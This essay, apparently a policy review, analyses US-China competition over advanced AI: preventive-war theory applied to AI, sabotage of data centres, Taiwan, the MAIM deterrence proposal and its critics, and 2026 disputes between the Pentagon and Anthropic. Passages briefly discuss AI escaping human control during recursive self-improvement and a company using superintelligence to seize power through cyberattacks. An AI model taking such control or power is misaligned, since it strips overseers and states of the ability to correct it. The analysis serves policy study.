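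*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a middle position. It considers four interpretations of China's aims and concludes that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

Chinese developers have begun to talk about self-improvement. At a state-backed technology forum in March, Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that the main AI trend of the coming year would be "self-evolution". *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo said developers could already see a practical path to it. Luo had reason to sound ambitious in front of policymakers and investors, but critics say Anthropic has similar incentives when it issues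 warnings. Chan adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI.

This evidence shows American companies racing one another to AGI, while China's government competes hardest over chips and the use of AI. Some Chinese companies want AGI too, and Beijing is paying more attention to it, but there is little sign so far that China's leaders have built their strategy around reaching it first. They could change their minds, especially if they came to believe that the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage.

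### The argument over keeping a democratic lead

Anthropic's leaders think the United States has to stay ahead whatever Beijing currently intends. In a policy paper on the years to 2028, Anthropic argues that countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for its use, so democracies must lead. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before joining Anthropic, told the Senate that chips and chipmaking tools are the most important factor the United States can control.

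Amodei's essay combines this aim with a slowdown. He fears a Chinese lead for two reasons. Projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party might take safety risks that American companies try to avoid. Even if they kept control of their AI, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He also wants the US government to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres.

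The newsletter writer Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows how a lead becomes dominance. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, better cyber defences or more factories that used AI. A lead matters if it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if China could attack American infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect or repair. Drones also require minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units, which a model's higher test score does not provide.

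CNAS similarly argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever reaches AGI wins, and argues that this belief underlies American export controls. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks that neither the United States nor China is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate, partly because Chinese companies are so close behind American ones. He wrote in June, before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, so his doubts about a runaway lead now need a stronger defence.

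Bauschard's objection about drones counts more against the idea that an American AI lead would bring American dominance than against Amodei's claim that China could dominate democracies. China already has the factories and supply chains that drones and robots require, so it might turn an AI lead into weapons more easily than the United States could. Amodei's claim still depends on how large China's lead is, how long it lasts and whether democracies can counter it, and he gives no figures for any of these.

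Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the state. This is only partly fair, because Amodei mentions the risk that Chinese projects will lose control of their AI before discussing what they could do if they kept it. But if a careless project could endanger everyone, the United States has an interest in making Chinese AI safer as well as in slowing its progress.

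Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay followed the pattern of a security dilemma. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...", treating a company executive's personal essay as if it were government policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants China's eventual cooperation while trying to hold it back and widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government that accepted Liu's description would have good reason to protect its own AI companies and treat foreign ones as a threat, even if it had never planned to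 race to AGI.

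## What a state that expects to fall behind might do

A state that expects a rival to pull ahead in AI can spend more on its own industry, steal the rival's technology, apply economic pressure, sabotage the rival's projects or attack them openly. The last two are forms of preventive action, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Governments have already begun using the milder responses. How much further they would go depends on what they expect to lose and whether they still see a less violent way to catch up.

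### From spending to armed attack

Investment provokes rivals least. China responded to American chip controls by trying to make its own chips, which it could do without threatening anyone. But chip factories take years to build, so investment offers little to a government that believes it has only months to act.

A state that expects to fall behind might steal the leader's technology. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage cites RAND research which found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state hackers. The same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Karl Mueller suggests in the same volume that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it thought it could make better use of the technology afterwards. Espionage would then be a priority, and successful theft would give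 China a reason not to attack American laboratories, because an attack would damage the projects it was copying. Better security at American companies would protect their lead, but it would also take away one of China's quickest ways to catch up without violence.

Followers, like leaders, can apply economic pressure. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals. Such pressure can backfire if it convinces the other side that time is running out. The United States cut off oil exports to Japan in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Mueller cites Japan's decision as an example of desperation leading a state into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly.

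Sabotage ranges from hidden interference with a model to an explosion at a power station. Mueller expects the response to depend on how outrageous the act is and how easily the victim can tell who did it. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but the source of a subtle cyberattack might stay hidden. Small attacks are therefore the hardest to deter, although they usually achieve less. Threatening to do the same in return may not help, because a state that is losing the race has less to lose from an exchange of sabotage. The victim would have to threaten something worse, and the attacker might not believe the threat.

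According to Mueller, a state that had already built AGI could also attack its rivals' projects to keep its advantage.

### Why a declining state might choose war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why they sometimes fail. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. The second is a commitment problem: a state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use that power later.

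Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and the winner of a war would keep all of it permanently. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning now, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1. It values each year at 0.9 of the year before, so 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 to it.

If the declining state stays at peace, the most its rival can offer it is the whole prize this year. From next year, the stronger rival will demand as much as the declining state would give up rather than fight. The table shows the results if the declining state's chance of winning a war falls to 0.1 or 0.45.

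| | Chance falls to 0.1 | Chance falls to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's yearly demand after the shift | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Yearly share left for the declining state | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Best possible value of peace | 1.81 | 4.96 |
| Value of fighting now | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Choice | War | Peace |

The rival can demand 0.01 more than its chance of winning because the declining state wants to avoid the cost of a war. In general, the declining state fights if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on next year and c is the cost of war. The left side is 0.31 in the first case and −0.005 in the second, and the right side is 0.001 in both. The declining state switches from accepting the demand to fighting when its chance of winning falls to about 0.44.

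A better deal exists even in the first case. If the rival took only half of the prize every year, each side would get 5 and both would avoid the losses of a war. But the rival would have no reason to keep to that deal once it could get 0.91, and both governments know this. The declining state might therefore go to war just because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it does not think that its rival is malicious or will attack later. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait in this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling much more of the world's oil would have given Iraq great bargaining power over it.

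In this model, the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. When power shifts after a year, the rival can compensate the declining state with a year of very generous terms. If power shifted after a month, the rival could offer only a month of those terms, and a fall in the declining state's power from 0.5 to 0.49 would be enough to cause a war. Very fast AI progress could therefore make even small expected losses of power dangerous.

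The declining state would prefer peace if war were destructive enough. If its chance of winning were about to fall to 0.1, the damage to it would have to exceed 4, or 40% of everything at stake. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage. Nuclear weapons also make a weakened state's threat to fight for its survival more believable, which limits what its rival can demand. Fearon adds that a rising state can avoid war by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let others gain territory to balance their own gains. An AI leader might similarly share chips or models, though it would have to share enough to give up much of its lead.

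An advantage from striking first creates a related danger. In a one-period version of Fearon's model, no peaceful division will keep both states from attacking if striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. These losses are measured as a share of the value of what the states are disputing. If each side would lose 10% of that value by fighting, and a state wins 65% of the time when it attacks first but 40% when it is attacked, the 25-point advantage exceeds the combined loss of 20%. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. But sabotage involves much smaller losses than war, so even a modest advantage from acting first could tempt a state to try it. Powell (2006) shows that Fearon's different kinds of commitment problem share the same basic mechanism.

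### Does AI create this problem?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and reaches a pessimistic conclusion. Other countries can usually punish a state that breaks a treaty, but they could not punish one with a decisive strategic advantage. According to the post, a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. Rivals who agreed would have little reason to trust any promise that country made beforehand.

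AI also involves a lot of private information. Satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs. Governments cannot always clear up misunderstandings by talking. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon explains that Japan could not have corrected the Russians without revealing the plans that gave it a chance. A government with an AI that was very good at hacking would have the same problem, because a convincing demonstration would show its rival which flaws to repair.

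In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon nevertheless rejects the case for attacking AI projects. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive, so he does not think a nuclear power's bargaining position would collapse when a rival reached AGI. This fits his earlier model, in which a declining state attacks only if the bargaining power it expects to lose is large compared with the harm it would suffer in a war. He also warns against assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary.

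Mueller is also fairly optimistic. AI would lead to an attack only if it gave leaders a new reason for one and deterrence failed. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should fail more often over AI than over other disputes, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Chinese leaders might even doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company. But Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that countries would need several more years to use it widely, and faster progress would leave less time for diplomacy.

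Brundage worries that a government might feel it had to strike, even on incomplete information, if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. American and Soviet leaders had years to develop ideas about deterrence, build trust through military talks and set up hotlines, but AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

The contributors also disagree about whether uncertainty would restrain states. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that any lead will probably be short, and that states will be too unsure of its size to take drastic action. Sarah Kreps expects uncertainty to make early strikes more likely. Both could be right about different kinds of action. A government unsure whether it faces a serious threat has little reason to start a war, but it might still risk limited sabotage that it could deny.

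*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a framework that Burdette and Demelash developed at RAND for judging these risks. The newsletter Import AI infers from their work that teaching policymakers about the power of AI could make an attack more likely. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered how the United States should respond if China reached AGI first. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity were inclined to recommend action against China's AI progress.

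Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its army. Washington would find this advice hard to follow, because AI companies can attract investors by making the opposite case and have a much louder voice in the debate.

### What past attacks and decisions not to attack suggest

Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting more people and money into a secret weapons programme. Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

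Governments have also considered such attacks and held back. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had atomic bombs, although some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening war. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and discussed striking North Korea's reactor in 1994. An attack on North Korea could have led to a war that devastated Seoul. Both countries later acquired nuclear weapons.

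In the cases where Israel and the United States did attack, the target could not do comparable damage in return. China and the United States could each destroy the other's cities, so these cases are weak evidence that either would bomb the other's data centres. But nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on a country's territory. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and struck its airfields, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The two countries were already at war, so the attack was less of an escalation than one between China and the United States would be. The record may also leave out sabotage that nobody discovered.

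Fear of decline has contributed to larger wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia could in principle have promised to be moderate in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would stay out of the crisis. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them much more willing to risk war, though it was not the only cause.

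His model does not fit every case. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War, although the standard models predict that a rising state will wait. China is rising in many industries even if it falls behind in AI, so a single measure of decline may not predict what it will do.

### Taiwan

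Taiwan is where fear about AI is most likely to combine with an older cause of war. China claims the island, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips that Nvidia designs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that rising tensions there could have extensive consequences, and recommends making high-end AI chips in the United States.

An interruption at TSMC would probably hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, because the United States already stops China from buying the best chips. A Chinese government that expected to lose the AI race might see a blockade of Taiwan, or a war over it, as a way to slow its rival. That government would have some reason to act early, because a blockade would do less harm to American AI as American factories take over more of the production.

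Chips alone seem unlikely to lead China to attack, because a war would disrupt its trade and risk a nuclear exchange. China also could not expect to run TSMC's factories after capturing them, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and expertise. But Fearon mentions in his 2025 chapter that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack. American bases in the region are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, though the United States could reduce the danger by using submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, which are harder to find.

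The more realistic danger, as with Germany in 1914, is that fear of decline would lead a government to take larger risks in a crisis that began for other reasons. Mueller adds that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions, even if AI had not caused the war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, think that the threat of sabotage could help to keep the peace. In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so no state dares to make one. They consider it a description of the situation that AI powers are already in as well as a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend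 the idea and set out the premises behind it:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully.
3. The most plausible way to get that far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated recursive self-improvement, which could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.
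4. People could lose control of AI during such a recursion, which would endanger the developer's allies as well as its rivals.
5. Governments will understand these dangers. Their spies and cyber forces already watch rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.
6. AI projects are easy to disrupt. They need huge data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, most companies have poor security, and the supply chains for chips are fragile.

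If this is true, a state that bids for dominance should expect its rivals to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such a bid could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing panic, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. MAIM is part of a wider strategy that also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making the economy and armed forces more competitive.

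The second premise, Fearon's commitment problem, is the easiest to accept. The first is much less certain, for the reasons Fearon gives about nuclear weapons, but MAIM requires only that governments believe it. The fourth gives states a reason to intervene even if they expect no attack, although a government would struggle to prove that a foreign project was about to escape control.

### The objections and the replies

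Soon after MAIM was published, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, later wrote *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which repeats the main objections and proposes an alternative.

A threat of sabotage works best if the other side knows what would trigger it, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a usable threshold, and that most projections put superintelligence months or years after it. They add that deterrence can work with vague limits. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to justify nuclear retaliation, yet no rival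 has taken down the American power grid.

The reply about timing is reasonable, since even the fast projection by Chan, Winter and colleagues spans more than a year. The proposed threshold is less convincing, because outsiders would see no sign of when people stopped directing the research. A rival could easily mistake today's AI-assisted acceleration for recursive self-improvement, or the reverse.

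This makes poor visibility a serious problem for MAIM. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would give states a reason to accept inspections. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without a rival's permission. But compute indicates only how much research a project could do, not how well it is going. METR's staff could not measure Anthropic's acceleration precisely even when working inside the company, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less.

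It is also unclear how much damage sabotage could do. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that frontier AI depends on large data centres and scarce chips, and that protecting them would divert time and money from research. An attacker could cause a delay without hitting every target. But developers can keep copies of a model in several places, so destroying a data centre would not necessarily destroy the model. If better algorithms account for most recent progress, as Kaplan says, a project could also continue with less compute than an attacker expected.

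Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, might restrain China more than the United States. The United States has far more compute, so China would have to destroy more to carry out its threat. As the weaker power, China would therefore have less reason to rely on MAIM.

Rehman and colleagues, along with Abecassis, also object that a state that gives up its superintelligence project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. A project that reached superintelligence before the attack came might even be able to block it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping the project, because small early attacks would slow it down, force its owner to spend money on protection and show that rivals were serious. This is a more modest claim than the original one,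 that no state would dare to make a bid, though they still expect the full range of responses to deter states in practice.

The most serious objection is Mazarr's fear that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that a misreading could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think he blames MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. They argue that rational states would threaten one another anyway, so it is better to agree on limited steps that come before an open attack. Without such an agreement, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer to start a war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models.

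Their reply works only if governments are already inclined to attack. Mazarr sees little sign of this in Washington or Beijing, and most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition. If he is right, adopting MAIM now would encourage each government to prepare attacks that it might never have considered. But if a government later became convinced that it faced subjugation, an agreed sequence of escalating responses could be safer than improvisation. Following the advice to build data centres in remote places would put fewer civilians at risk, but it might also make an attacker more willing to strike them.

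The comparison with nuclear weapons has caused much confusion. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower gained by attacking first because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival that has not attacked anyone. Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that states could rely on retaliation or identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ and call the comparison a teaching aid. They argue that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because fear of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who the saboteur is. They consider American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme a closer parallel.

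That answers the objection but removes a good deal of support for MAIM. The long nuclear peace is no longer evidence that it would work, and in Iran's case force was used repeatedly against a much weaker country without nuclear weapons. Hidden sabotage is also a poor way to send a message, because a developer may mistake it for an ordinary fault, or blame the wrong country and retaliate against that country.

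### Mutual restraint

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, also includes better intelligence about foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection against the damage AI could do. He considers protection the most important part, and it would cover AI companies, data centres, power grids, computer networks and disaster services, so that neither a rival nor a terrorist could expect to cripple the country.

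Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance much faster in some fields than in others. No country would then gain complete dominance in a single moment, and governments would have more to fear from a series of AI-assisted attacks and accidents. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is compatible with this view, but a full intelligence explosion would not be. Mazarr thinks his strategy would still soften the shock of a more sudden change.

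A promise not to attack addresses only half of the commitment problem, because the state that is falling behind also needs to believe that the leader will not exploit its power later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy. It identifies two difficulties. First, a penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was dominant. Second, even a sincere government can change its mind or lose office.

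The United States could make public promises that would damage its reputation if it broke them, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. Patell and Guest see more potential in "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make aggression difficult or impossible. They discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI system's behaviour, using hardware to block some capabilities and changing who can authorise certain uses. Rivals would still have to check that the restrictions were real, and some of the more ambitious ideas need technology that does not exist.

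A US promise of restraint can help even if China's leaders do not fully believe it. They may already doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. If they gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, they would put the overall danger at 12.5%. Persuading them that the last had only a 25% chance would halve that estimate, which might be enough to keep them from attacking. The promise would also need to last only until China caught up or found another form of protection.

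Most of the relevant AI belongs to companies, but foreign governments may not distinguish between a company's AI and the state's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A promise from the US government that left out Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not reassure the Chinese government.

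### Riding out the transition

Mazarr's RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rely less on promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops. The country would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve little, and build defences that could adapt quickly to an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down. It was inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

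The main attraction of resilience is that the United States could start building it without China's agreement. It would also be useful if the threat were an accident or a criminal instead of a foreign army. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country that copes a little better with AI accidents could gain a decisive competitive advantage over time. But spare capacity and tighter security cost money, and Mueller warns in an earlier chapter that private companies may resist paying for protection they do not think they need. An attacker can also look for whatever those companies have left unprotected.

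Mazarr's strategy and Rideout both conflict with MAIM over how vulnerable AI projects should be. MAIM depends on them remaining exposed to sabotage, and its supporters warn that heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. In Fearon's terms, a follower that sees its rival's data centres becoming harder to attack may decide to act while it still can. That risk would be smaller if both countries improved their defences gradually and neither was close to a breakthrough. Another drawback of protection is that if both countries made their AI projects safe from attack, neither could stop the other's by force, even if people were losing control of it.

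## Governments and AI companies: who would control the technology

A government needs some control over its country's AI developers to deter a rival, promise it restraint or protect data centres. In the United States, private companies own the leading models and employ the people who build them. Some analysts predict that the government will take control once officials see AI as decisive for national security. Others expect the companies to become powers in their own right, because officials will depend on them.

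### The forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a takeover in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, in roughly these steps:

1. AI becomes visibly better and more profitable. By 2025 or 2026 it outperforms people with doctorates at solving problems and earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028 agents start to automate software engineering widely.
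2. Leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close.
3. Something frightening happens. AI might help a novice make a biological weapon or hack a critical system by itself, or officials might discover Chinese spies inside the leading companies.
4. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress ask whether the country needs an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.
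5. The leading companies agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.
6. An intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029 and produces superintelligence by 2030.

Aschenbrenner relies on two precedents. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still dismissing fears of Covid, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full programme began only in December 1941.

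Both cases show that a government can act suddenly after a long delay. The forecast is hard to test, however, because it predicts inaction almost until the takeover. The comparison with the bomb is also imperfect, because in 1941 there was no atomic bomb industry for the government to take over, whereas AI companies have investors, customers and lobbyists who would resist.

RAND's *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) had already described a similar outcome in a scenario called "U.S. Government Takeover". AI advances quickly, and the US government, fearing a catastrophe, abandons its usual light regulation of software. Nationalisation and sweeping rules give it and a few partners, such as the United Kingdom, a monopoly over AI computing resources, data centres, advanced algorithms and talent. Other governments then start their own programmes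 for fear of falling behind, and the economies of countries that cannot develop AI suffer.

This is one of four scenarios, and the team does not say how likely it is. The same essay gives a reason to doubt that such a monopoly could work: AI lacks obvious inputs for a government to control. This understates how much a government could control at the frontier, where a few companies depend on scarce chips, but it is a serious problem for a monopoly that has to last. If software keeps improving at its recent pace, an outsider could match the government's model two years later with about a fortieth of the compute. Keeping the best algorithms secret would slow this down, but the government would still have to police smaller data centres every year.

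Aschenbrenner says he is mainly describing what will happen, whether or not people like it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objects that his account helps create the dangerous world it describes by teaching officials to see AI as a matter of national defence. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". This recommendation is only weak evidence that such a project will follow.

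### Three degrees of control

People who predict a government project often mean different things by it. The main difference is whether a company could still refuse what the government wanted.

| Arrangement | Who owns the models | What the government relies on | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary partnership | Companies | Persuasion and the threat of later laws | Yes |
| Contracts and security rules | Companies | Purchases, vetting of staff, restrictions on use and sale | In part, but it may lose business or face penalties |
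| Full nationalisation | Government | Direct orders | No |

Aschenbrenner thinks literal nationalisation is possible but unnecessary. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government. The companies would survive, but their researchers would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. He points out that even this would give companies an unusually large role compared with American nuclear weapons, for which private firms make components but are never allowed to possess a finished weapon.

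Full nationalisation would be much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman needed authority from Congress to seize steel mills during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A government could get most of what it wanted more cheaply through contracts and rules. Companies could keep their names and shareholders while officials decided which models they trained and who could use them, so a takeover might be hard to recognise.

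### Companies as powers in their own right

The opposite prediction rests on officials' dependence on the companies. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal argues that it is mainly the leading companies that can develop new models and understand their strengths and weaknesses. He says this makes the companies indispensable partners for states and "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right".

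For half a century, public money drove the discoveries behind much of American power, including nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. Segal writes that AI innovation now comes mainly from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Washington invested about $3.3 billion in AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The private figure is about 33 times as much, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the public figure excludes military research and the private one covers much more than research.

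Segal describes several ways companies could use their position. They could set technical and safety standards before governments do, which would make later regulation harder. In a dispute over taxes or content rules, they could cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models. They could also know more than their regulators, leaving governments unprepared for a sudden jump in what models can do. A company that reached superintelligence might be able to seize power by launching cyberattacks or building new weapons. Segal does not treat superintelligence as certain, and most of his argument does not depend on it.

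The companies' greatest advantage over governments is probably knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, knew about the new weaknesses in encryption before the US government did. Governments can reduce their dependence on the companies for this knowledge by testing models themselves, as Britain's AISI does.

Money gives companies less protection. A company needs electricity, building permits, export licences and courts that enforce its contracts, and a government can withhold all of these. A company might frighten a small country by threatening to withdraw a model, but the United States could respond by restricting the company's chips or foreign sales. The prediction also fits China less well, because for a decade Beijing has had a policy of "military-civil fusion" that speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to its armed forces.

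If AI companies are becoming independent powers, they should be able to refuse a government's demands without much harm to themselves. If the government is instead going to take them over, it should be able to make them obey and should be starting to direct their research. Events in the United States in 2026 allow a rough test of both predictions.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest conflict began over a contract, when Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger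 military systems. Segal sees this as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others, and notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

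The designation is strong evidence that the government can hurt a company that rejects its terms, which counts against the idea that AI companies are already independent powers. It is much weaker evidence for a national project, because a government that wanted to unite the country's best developers would have little reason to push one of them out of its supply chain. Hegseth's warning was more direct evidence for a takeover, but he was threatening to compel one supplier, and the Pentagon chose a penalty that excluded Anthropic instead.

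The dispute moderately supports Segal's claim that companies have become indispensable. The armed forces were relying on Claude during a military operation while their department called its maker, Anthropic, a risk. Anthropic also kept its position on surveillance and weapons, and its chief executive signed an agreement with the president at the White House four days after the company lost in the appeals court.

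The appeals court's reasoning may matter more in the long run than the penalty. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every company that trains and updates a model has that ability. If other courts apply the argument widely, the Pentagon could demand models that the supplier cannot alter after delivery, or insist on approving each change. Such contract terms would give the government control over the military's copies of a model, but not over the research that produces the next one. The California ruling limits the government's power by making it harder for officials to punish a company for publicly disagreeing with them.

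### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and here it does not mean AI far better than humans (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

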